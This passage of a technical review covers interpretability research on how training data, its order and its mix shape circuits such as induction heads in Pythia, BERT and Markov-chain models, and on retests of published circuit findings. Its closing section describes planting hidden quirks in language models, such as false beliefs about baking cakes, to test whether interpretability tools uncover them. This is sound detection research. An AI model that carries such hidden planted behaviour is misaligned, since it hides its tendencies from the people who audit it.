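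Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is absolutely necessary, which goes further than the evidence. Their grammar also changed which words were common from one document to the next, so a model could gain by looking back at the current document. In the language without a grammar, the same rules applied everywhere and looking back further gave no advantage. A fairer comparison would use a language without nesting whose rules vary between documents, such as sequences from different Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained models on sequences from many such chains in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, and induction heads formed. Whether induction heads form seems to depend on whether earlier parts of a text carry information about later parts that the model can't get from its weights.

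### Tracing a head back to its training examples

In natural text, researchers can't list the hidden variables, but they can estimate which passages helped a particular head to form. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a head and find the period in which it forms. For the main induction head in Pythia-14M, this was roughly steps 1,000 to 2,000.
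2. Define a measure f of what the head does. For an induction head, f is how much its output directly raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, it is the average attention to the previous token.
3. Estimate how much each training example z in that period raises f:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

4. Retrain the model with the most influential examples removed or repeated, and compare it with models in which the same number of random examples were removed or repeated.

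In the formula, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example z and ∇f is the gradient of the measure, both taken only over the head's own weights. H describes how the loss curves as those weights change. Counting z more heavily in training moves the head's weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), and the formula estimates how much this movement raises f. Calculating H exactly would take too much computation, so Chen and colleagues approximated it.

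They removed or repeated about a tenth of the examples. Removing the influential examples delayed the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. The retrained models kept Pythia's original seed and data order, which isolates the effect of changing the data but doesn't show how much that effect varies between seeds.

The passages that most influenced induction heads were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, computer code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues also inserted other passages with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and unpredictability. These worked less well, so simple repetition doesn't explain the whole effect.

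The same kind of data raised induction scores across model sizes. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the passages most influential in Pythia-14M and write programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the training period by 10–16% in all four models. In Pythia-160M, patterns from Pythia-14M raised the score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for patterns from Pythia-160M itself.

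The heads eventually reached similar scores whether researchers removed or repeated the influential examples. The examples therefore affected how quickly the heads formed more than how strong they became. They were necessary only for the circuit to form at the usual time, although Chen and colleagues call them necessary for the circuit itself. Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during the period of formation. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked when swapped into that period, although this did not test reordering the whole dataset.

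One reason may be that induction helps predict so much text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that a model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in a 41.7-billion-token training set by copying what followed an earlier match. Removing the most repetitive tenth of the passages would leave plenty of others from which a model could learn the same mechanism.

Models with similar final scores may rely on different heads. In Pythia-14M, the induction heads kept their roles under every change to the data. In Pythia-160M, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, apparently taking over its role.

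The models' ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions rose and fell with their induction heads. Chen and colleagues regard this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The result is consistent with the ablations by Olsson and colleagues, but the ablations are still the more direct test because repetitive text might also improve the use of context through other components.

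### When a delay changes the outcome

In Pythia, changing the data altered when a circuit formed. In experiments by Kawata and colleagues and Rohweder and colleagues, it altered which mechanism formed, or whether one formed. These effects can be connected, because delaying one circuit may give a different circuit time to take its place.

Gibson and colleagues showed this with their Markov chains. Each chain has a table that gives, for each of ten symbols, the probability of every possible next symbol. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K different chains, and it could learn to predict them in two ways. It could use a version of an induction head to count which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, which works for any chain, including new ones. Or it could identify which of the K chains had produced the sequence and use that chain's table, stored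 in its weights.

The memorising circuit averages information about pairs of neighbouring symbols over the whole sequence, and a later MLP uses the average to select the table. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from a different chain, the model's predictions followed the other chain's table. Rohweder and colleagues prove that the best predictions on hierarchical data require a model to combine evidence from several parts of a sequence. Their theory has a gap, because a model can combine evidence by averaging, as this circuit does, without an induction head.

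The number of chains determined which circuit formed:

| Number of chains | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The memorising circuit, with no induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head, later replaced by the memorising circuit |
| Above about 7,000 | An induction head that remains |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because models with thousands of chains were still slowly memorising them when training ended. It probably reflects how many tables the model can store and retrieve. The lower threshold depends on how quickly each circuit forms. Memorisation takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. Whichever circuit predicts well first reduces the error that the other could learn from.

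To test this explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction circuit by shrinking the gradient on first-layer attention to the previous symbol. This roughly doubled the lower threshold without changing the architecture or the data. On those figures, a model trained on 150 chains would normally form an induction head, but would memorise the chains if its induction circuit learned more slowly. They also sped up memorisation by giving the later MLP the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

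Close to the threshold, changing the seed was enough to change the result. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with different seeds on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

The Pythia models didn't switch to another mechanism, probably because natural text is far too varied to memorise, so a delayed induction head was still useful. But Chen and colleagues studied only about the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. In the Markov chain models, an induction head could form and then disappear much later, so similar scores early in training don't guarantee that the models will end with the same circuit.

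## Experiments that change the order of the training data

If a circuit that forms early can stop a competing circuit from forming, the order of the training data may matter as well as its content. Two models trained on the same text in different orders could end up with different circuits. This would be a case of path dependence, where the finished model depends on the course of training as well as on the data.

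Order can matter because each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced. For example, a model might have a single weight, w, that starts at 0, and two training examples that pull it towards 1 and 3. If each update moves w halfway to its target, training on the example with target 1 first takes w to 0.5 and then to 1.75, while the reverse order takes it to 1.5 and then to 1.25. In both orders, the more recent example has more influence. If each update moves w a fraction η of the way to its target, the two final values differ by 2η², so order matters much less when the steps are small.

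If training continued with smaller and smaller steps, both orders would settle near 2, because this model has only one best solution. A language model has many, so an early difference could in principle lead to a different solution.

### Order, mix and blocked mechanisms

A pure reordering shows the model the same examples, each the same number of times, in a different order. Many experiments on training order also change how often some examples appear. Researchers can instead leave the data unchanged and block a mechanism for part of training, for instance by penalising the attention pattern it depends on.

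The effect of training order is easy to confuse with the effect of the data's proportions. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to infer linear and quadratic functions from examples. Their sequential schedule used linear functions for the first half of training and quadratic ones for the second, while their random schedule picked one of the two types at every step. Both schedules contain about equal amounts of each type, so comparing them tests the effect of order. But their "mixed" schedule used only linear functions in the first half and both types equally in the second, so three-quarters of its functions were linear. If the mixed schedule gives a different result, the proportions could be the reason.

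Rød and colleagues report that models recovered fastest from misleading examples in a prompt after sequential training on the target type of function. This may simply reflect what the models were trained on most recently.

### Reshuffling with the same initial weights

The simplest way to test the effect of data order is to keep the initial weights fixed and reshuffle the data. Dahiya and Blondin did this in some of their Pythia-160M runs, and the early preference for the repeated name appeared in those runs too.

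*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect in image models. The researchers took a vision transformer and a ResNet (a convolutional network), both pretrained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned them to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same. They then tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of object to find out whether they had learned a general rule.

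The vision transformers trained on random closed curves had a median accuracy over five runs of 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects. But one of the five did much worse on all three, as did two of the five ResNets trained on handwritten characters. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and the researchers conclude that the order of the examples determined whether a model found the general rule.

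There are some reasons for caution. Training made 70 passes through 6,400 images in batches of 128, so reshuffling also changed which images shared a batch. The researchers added a new classifier to each pretrained network. Such a layer normally starts from random weights, so the seed changed those too unless the researchers fixed them separately. Only these two of the eight combinations of pretrained network and training set had runs that fell behind on all three unfamiliar sets.

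Tartaglini and colleagues measured accuracy but did not look for circuits. The weaker runs may have learned a different rule that worked only for objects like those in training, as some of the question-forming models did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, or a less reliable version of the same rule as the stronger runs.

### Putting the most useful passages first

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reordered training text to make one circuit in a language model form sooner. They described the previous-token head's role as binding, and the induction head's role as matching and transport (copying).

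They chose the passages by scoring a large pool of text with mechanistic data attribution, using checkpoints of a separate 350-million-parameter model from when binding and matching were developing. "Joint" passages scored highly for both roles, and "matching" passages scored highly for matching. Since matching relies on binding, they expected joint passages to be more useful at the start.

They tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model on the same selected passages in three orders. After 2.5 billion tokens, the perplexities were:

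| Order | All text | Mathematics | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, then matching | 7.669 | 18.383 | 4.043 | 41.425 |
| Interleaved | 7.687 | 18.427 | 4.056 | 41.372 |
| Matching, then joint | 7.702 | 18.424 | 4.070 | 41.276 |

The expected order gave the lowest overall perplexity, but it was only 0.24% lower than with interleaving and 0.43% lower than with the reverse order. On web text, the ranking was reversed. Each order had only one run, so these differences could be due to chance.

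A related comparison gives a rough measure of how much results vary between runs. In three pairs of runs, each pair with different initial weights, the researchers compared a model that saw the selected passages first with a control. After 3 billion tokens, the first model's perplexity was lower than the control's by 1.26%, 1.58% and 1.00%, a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The gain looks real, since it appeared in all three pairs. But the 0.24% difference between two orders of the selected passages is smaller than the typical variation between pairs.

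The longest experiment used models with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text. The reordered model trained first on 1.2 billion tokens of selected passages, 40% of them joint and the rest matching. The control had the same passages scattered through its training. The comparison isolates order unusually well because both models started from the same weights and, at each point in training, received text from the same domains, such as code or books.

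After 82 billion tokens, the reordered model's perplexity was already below the control's final 12.558, and it finished at 12.503. It reached the control's score with 18% less text, but both models were improving so slowly by then that a small difference in perplexity corresponded to a large difference in text. The control's perplexity fell by only 0.37% over its last 18 billion tokens, and the final gap between the models was 0.43%. Each model was trained only once, so it isn't clear that another pair would show a lasting gap of this size.

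Perplexity on web text improved in this larger model, and Chinese web text had the largest gain of any domain, at 1.4%. The slight worsening on web text at 160 million parameters may therefore have been noise, or it may occur only in smaller models.

The choice of passages seems to matter more than their order. When the researchers scored passages with the checkpoint where matching was forming instead of the scoring model's final checkpoint, perplexity after 1.2 billion tokens was 2.57% lower. That comparison also had only one run per condition and was made early in training, when gaps between models tend to be larger.

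### Same roles, different heads

The reordered 1.5-billion-parameter model did form its circuit earlier. Chen, Cheng and colleagues followed 272 tokens that the control predicted badly at 300 million training tokens. They counted a failure as a circuit failure if the text contained an unambiguous clue that the model was unable to use:

| Training tokens | Circuit failures, control | Circuit failures, reordered |
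|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 37 | 50 |
| 0.6 billion | 9 | 1 |
| 1.2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 0 |

By this measure, reordering changed when the circuit became usable, but both models soon reached the same point.

The heads responsible for these roles changed within a training run, although the roles themselves persisted. None of the top heads at 300 million tokens were among the top eight at the end. Xu found similar turnover in other models, as did Tigges and colleagues. The researchers did not compare the final heads of the two models, so the result doesn't show whether the order of the training data changed which heads took on each role.

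They also measured matching in a fixed set of heads chosen from the control at 800 million tokens. The reordered model scored higher than the control on these heads up to 1.2 billion tokens, but not at 100 billion. That is weak evidence that the difference in mechanism had disappeared, because other heads might have been doing the matching by then.

### Sorting the whole training set

Elgaar and Amiri reordered far more of the training data. For *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), they trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They kept the same 2,048-token passages throughout and either shuffled them or sorted them from the lowest to the highest value of one of three scores:

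- the average age at which people learn the words in the passage
- the average frequency of the words
- verb variation, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs

Passages with higher scores tended to be harder for trained models to predict, so each order ran roughly from easy to hard. This was true even of sorting by frequency, which put passages with rarer words first, because many of those passages were highly predictable computer code.

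Elgaar and Amiri compared the course of training using the same kind of analysis as PolyPythias. They fitted one five-state model to weight statistics from the 14-million-parameter runs under all four orders. The runs went through a shared sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each. For example, models trained on text sorted by word frequency spent longer in the second state. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting changes how long each phase lasts and what text the model is trained on during it, but doesn't create new phases.

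This fits the finding that putting useful passages first made a circuit form sooner, but it is weak evidence that the circuits were the same. Statistics such as the overall size of the weights are too coarse to distinguish two sets of heads, or even two algorithms. Fitting one model to all the orders at once also makes them more likely to appear to share the same phases.

Sorting had clearer effects on the stability of the smaller models. With shuffled text, their loss eventually began to rise, and at the same time a few directions came to dominate the output matrix, which produces the logits. Sorted text largely prevented this in models with up to 160 million parameters, but the benefit almost disappeared at 410 million. In a 31-million-parameter model, sorting the text in descending order of verb variation improved accuracy much less than sorting it in ascending order.

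Scores on some individual skills changed a great deal. On one type of "wh-" question, the 31-million-parameter model scored 74% when its training text was sorted by verb variation and 56% when the text was shuffled. The 410-million-parameter model scored 82% and 84%. On phrases such as "at least" and "at most", sorting by word frequency lowered the 70-million-parameter model's score from 76% to 44%, but raised the largest model's score from 86% to 89%. With text sorted by age of learning, scores on the same test were 26%, 75%, 66%, 88% and 82% as model size increased. This irregular pattern suggests that chance plays a large part.

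Although the set of passages was fixed, sorting changed the mix of text at each point in training. Sorting by frequency moved code and technical forums towards the beginning, medical abstracts towards the middle and general web text towards the end. The effects could come from this ordering of sources and have little to do with how easy or hard the language is. Models trained on sorted passages also finish training on an unusual selection of text, which could affect their final scores. As Elgaar and Amiri suggest, sorting the passages separately within each source would help distinguish these explanations.

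### The plateau before factual recall

Some training schedules are designed to make a particular circuit form sooner. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers reworded the biographies each time and tested the models on new wordings, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

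The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was. Their loss then plateaued for a long time at the lowest value possible without knowing anything about specific individuals. For example, with 100 equally common university subjects, that value is ln 100, or about 4.6. Finally, the models began to learn which attributes belonged to whom. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

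Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to a missing attention circuit. Previous researchers had found that early attention layers combine the parts of a name, MLPs retrieve facts about that person, and later attention layers move the relevant fact to where the model uses it. Until that last step works, errors in predicting an attribute don't flow back efficiently to the positions where the model processes the name, so the MLPs receive little useful information about what to store.

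To test this, they trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then restarted training from the same initial weights but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those from a checkpoint:

- With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.
- During the plateau, later patterns worked better than earlier ones, even though the reference model's performance had not changed.
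- Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those from before training.

Early in training, the model attends mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "works for", and less to the person's name. This pattern helps it guess a plausible employer, but can slow down the next stage, when it has to learn the right one.

Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by showing the model some people more often than others. They made the frequency of the i-th most common person proportional to i^(−α), and the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. However, the model then learns slowly about rare people.

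A warm-up schedule avoids much of this trade-off. The model first trains on a small group of people, so that the circuit forms quickly, and then on everyone equally. When there were many people to learn about, this schedule produced more knowledge by the end of training than equal frequencies or the best fixed value of α. Apparently the model can reuse the circuit it formed on a few people to learn about the rest.

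The warm-up changes the mix of the training data as well as its order, because people in the first group appear more often overall. To change only the order, they would have to appear less often later. Most of the experiments used a single seed, although the basic three-phase pattern held across five. The researchers did not check whether models trained on different schedules ended up with different circuits.

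Later data can also damage what a model has learned without replacing the circuit. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, the models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while the attention patterns hardly changed. A small MLP with no attention showed the same kind of forgetting. This suggests the new data overwrote stored facts and left the attention part of the recall circuit largely intact.

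### Blocking syntactic attention

The clearest case of path dependence comes from an experiment that did not change the data. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. During normal training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly begin to focus on grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Accuracy on grammar tests rises soon after this syntactic attention appears.

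The researchers controlled it by adding a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. They trained three seeds for each setting and compared the models after 100,000 steps:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Accuracy on grammar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
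| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the researchers penalised syntactic attention, the loss dropped sharply around step 6,000, earlier than the main drop in normal training. They infer that the model had learned a competing strategy that syntactic attention usually suppresses. They suggest that this strategy relies less on sentence structure and treats the text more like an unordered collection of words, but they did not identify a circuit for it.

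The effect of removing the penalty depended on timing. Removing it well before the rival strategy took hold made syntactic attention form sooner and more strongly than usual. When the penalty stayed in place much longer, syntactic attention never showed its usual sharp rise. Removing the penalty during the rival strategy's breakthrough produced the worst models.

After the penalty ended, all these models had the same loss function and the same kind of data, but they still differed because of their earlier training. Gibson and colleagues found something similar when they slowed the induction circuit and a memorising circuit took its place.

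The experiment shows that early training can determine which strategy a model uses much later, but it does not show that reordering the text would be enough to do this. The penalty acted directly on attention at every step, whereas reordering the data would probably affect any one mechanism much less. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a model cannot adopt the rival strategy first and syntactic attention afterwards, because syntactic attention might still have formed with more training. The small benefit of a brief penalty was no longer statistically significant in longer runs.

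### A record of when the model learned something

Training order can leave a lasting trace in a model's activations, even where no one has shown that it changes the model's circuits. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages. Each stage taught the model facts about a different group of famous people, using invented names such as "sjdhf" so that it could not draw on facts about them from its earlier training. The stages were otherwise alike.

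Afterwards, they asked the model a new question about each name and recorded its activations. They averaged these over the names from each stage, giving six vectors, c₁ to c₆. To look for a trace of the training order, they averaged c₁ − c₆ over several runs and prompts to get a direction, then measured how far along it each vector lay. The six stages appeared in exactly the order of training.

This method is almost guaranteed to separate stages 1 and 6, but it doesn't force the other four to fall in order between them. The result also held in two runs that the researchers had not used to calculate the direction. They found the same order when they calculated the direction from most other pairs of stages, including stages 5 and 6, although some directions based on neighbouring early stages put a few vectors in the wrong place.

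A linear probe could tell whether a name came from the first or last stage with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even for names the probe had not been trained on. Accuracy was lower for neighbouring stages. The probes failed when the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, so the signal came from the order of the stages and not from differences between the names.

The direction mainly tracks how recently the model saw a name. When the researchers repeated one group as a seventh stage, its average moved to the "most recent" end. More training on a group also moved its average toward the same end.

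But recency can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model for 30 more epochs (complete passes through the data) on all six groups mixed together, so that every name had appeared equally recently. The six averages still stayed in their original order. Probe accuracy fell only to about 63%, dropping during the first few epochs and then staying fairly level. The researchers suggest that gradient descent doesn't remove the difference because it does no harm.

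The traces from four separate fine-tuning runs were also roughly parallel, even though the runs used different invented names and test questions. All four runs started from the same pretrained model and therefore shared a coordinate system, so this result does not show that all language models record training order in the same direction. Models trained from different random weights have residual streams in different orientations. Even if they all recorded order, the directions from two models in a 2,048-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 before alignment.

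Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model and that fine-tuning used it. They found some support for this, since a direction that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones also puts the stages in order. Similar fine-tuning from the same weights might instead create a similar direction each time. Either way, the parallel traces are not evidence that independently trained models would share a direction.

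A probe can read information that the model never uses. With extra fine-tuning, the model could identify with about 80% accuracy the stage in which it had learned a new test name, so the information is at least available to it. The model represents names from different stages differently, but it could still use the same circuits to answer questions about all of them.

### Does order change the finished circuit?

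There is good evidence that training order can change the speed of learning and leave lasting traces. The experiments on image models suggest that it can sometimes change the model's strategy too. To show that order can cause a lasting change of circuit in a language model, researchers would have to start two models from the same weights, train them on the same text in different orders and find different mechanisms at the end. The 100-billion-token experiment came closest, but it compared the final models mainly by their perplexity. The BERT experiment found a lasting change of strategy, but it changed the loss rather than the order of the data.

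Order is most likely to matter when two mechanisms can do the same job and form at nearly the same speed. With 94 Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues found that changing only the seed could change whether an induction head formed early, so changing only the data order might do the same. Order probably matters less for induction heads in models trained on ordinary text, because repeated text appears throughout training and probably no other mechanism does the same job and forms nearly as fast.

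Ordinary shuffling also gives every long stretch of training almost the same mix of data, so a different shuffle can change little. Order can matter more when training is split into stages with different data. Elgaar and Amiri note that OLMo 2's developers followed a long first stage with a shorter one that contained more high-quality text. OLMo-2-1B's circuit for indirect object identification weakened after the final stage. This could be an effect of data order, if the new data, rather than the falling learning rate, caused it.

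## Published findings retested on other models

Researchers have retested several well-known interpretability claims with new models, prompts or training methods. They have usually found that a claim holds under narrower conditions, rather than fully confirming or refuting it.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

"In-context learning" can mean that a model predicts later tokens in a passage better than early ones because it has more preceding text to use. It can also mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples ("Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:") and the model continues the pattern ("Cairo"). Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the first, which they measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of this fall in large models. They had strong causal evidence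 for small models without MLPs but mainly correlational evidence for large ones, and they called their case preliminary.

Later researchers often credited induction heads with few-shot learning too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. They scored each head for this role in three steps:

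1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert the average output while the model reads the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In seven of the 12 models, none of the top 2% of heads by function-vector score were in the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. However, a typical function-vector head still had a higher induction score than about 90% of all heads, so earlier ablations of induction heads had probably removed some function-vector heads as well.

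Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads reduced it severely. The loss measure, by contrast, depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot learning, so a study of very small models would have missed the difference.

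*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in three new models of up to 3 billion parameters. But induction heads mattered more, on both measures, in a model deepened during training by copying its layers and in one that runs some layers twice. The split seems general, but the importance of induction heads depends on how developers build the model.

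Many function-vector heads in Pythia began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a stepping stone to the later mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested whether few-shot learning needs strong induction by training a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on tokens that it could have predicted by copying. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model, but it still formed function-vector heads. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, it averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model.

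So few-shot learning doesn't require strong copying, at least in this set-up. But the main comparison used one seed, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads, which may have been enough to help few-shot learning develop.

Part of the original hypothesis may hold if induction heads are defined more broadly. Olsson and colleagues had also suggested that induction heads could match similar words as well as identical ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole words and help with tasks such as translation. Ablating the ordinary token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Tests on random tokens probably miss many concept-level heads, because random tokens rarely form meaningful words. The best-supported claim is that token-level induction heads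 copy repeated text and help models predict later tokens. They do not seem to be the main mechanism of few-shot learning in larger models.

### The indirect-object circuit on new prompts

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit detects the repeated name, excludes it and copies the other one. They also reported that their tests revealed gaps in this explanation.

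Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added the sentence "Mary was happy" before the final one. Both names now appear twice, so a rule that rejects repeated names can't choose between them. GPT-2 Small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. The researchers measured the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one, in the full model and in the circuit alone:

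| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because researchers test a circuit by replacing all activity outside it with averages. The original circuit takes in information about repetition only at the second "John", since "John" was the only repeated name in the original prompts. On the new prompts, it can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too, so it suppresses "John" and gets the right answer, while the full model responds to both repetitions.

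When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% overlap in edges. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The evidence supports this for the components, but less so for the three-step explanation, which doesn't explain why the full model still prefers "Mary".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for ordinary prompts on which the circuit and the model disagreed most. They ran a million combinations of normal and corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. It averaged 5.2 and reached 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. The circuit for the years task was sturdier, with an average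 of 2.1 and a maximum of 5.3. Even in its ten worst cases, it agreed with the model on the most likely answer.

This test was harsh because the corrupted prompts could change the object and place, whereas the usual ones change only the names. Some of the disagreement may come from those extra changes. Still, an explanation can clearly score well on average and fail on a group of prompts.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of seven versions of the task, such as one with three people instead of two. They made 21 comparisons between versions across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in three comparisons, only one did in 14, and neither did in four. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports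 that circuits traced on individual prompts cluster by prompt format in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, so these failures to transfer are more informative than a difference between two lists of edges. But Rai and colleagues allowed for noise by resampling the test prompts, not by repeating the circuit search, so some failures could be due to chance in the search.

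### The same task in other models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the overall circuit in GPT-2 Medium. A "negative mover" head in that model lowers the score of the wrong name, which doesn't happen in GPT-2 Small. It does happen in Pythia, so the difference isn't simply between model families.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, counted the attention heads that carry the answer. They took two prompts with different right answers and copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from the first prompt to the second. If the model then gave the first prompt's answer, those heads carried it. In GPT-2 Small, it took three heads for this to work on more than 90% of prompts. It took only two in each of five models with the same architecture but different seeds. Those five share a training recipe,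 so GPT-2 Small's third head may come from its recipe rather than its seed.

Ten runs of Pythia-160M varied more, although all were 91–99% accurate on the task. Two needed one head to deliver the answer, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the researchers found had five. The 90% cutoff can exaggerate small differences between runs, but the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. The number of heads that deliver the answer clearly doesn't generalise, even to a new seed, but all ten runs could still follow the same three steps, because this test covers only the delivery of the answer.

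Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many attention heads had to be ablated to remove 80% of a model's preference for the right name. The count was two to five in three Pythia models and one in each of three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and recipe.

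Another reason for doubt is that the critical head in the two larger Qwen models is in the first layer, before the model has combined much information about the names. Disabling first-layer attention also destroyed these models' recall of facts, which looks more like general damage than the removal of a circuit for one task.

### Neurons that respond to one class

Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that neurons that respond to a single output class harm a network's performance. Early interpretability researchers had been encouraged to find such neurons because they are easy to name, and it was natural to assume that networks rely on them. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues explained the result by showing that the neurons are a remnant of early training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount both findings in *Position*, which argues for studying how models develop.

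A remnant may once have been useful, and examining only the finished network would not reveal that. The early induction heads in Pythia-1B that became attention sinks are a similar case. The result for class-selective neurons means that being easy to interpret is poor evidence that a neuron matters. It doesn't imply that every easily interpreted neuron is useless. A language-model neuron that responds to JavaScript, for example, isn't selective for an output class in the same sense.

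### Finding behaviour that researchers planted

To test whether interpretability tools can uncover hidden behaviour, researchers train a "model organism", a model with a known quirk, and see whether the tools reveal the quirk. The tools had done well in earlier tests. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the results depend on the method used to plant the quirk. An earlier version of the paper covered 54 variants of two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and the current version covers 61.

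Each model learned one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods. Six add a final round of training to a finished model, using example conversations, synthetic documents about the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, "integrated" training, puts the quirk into the data for the preference stage that the model's developers already use.

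A strong quirk is easier to detect than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted training until the variants showed each quirk about equally often. Most variants were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. They then applied four tools:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations, which can exaggerate the quirk in the output.
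- The logit lens translates activations into the tokens they would promote.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens designed to work better in early layers.

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, but these gave little usable signal. In the main tests, the tools had access to the original model for comparison, and the prompts for the oracles and steering were unrelated to the quirk.

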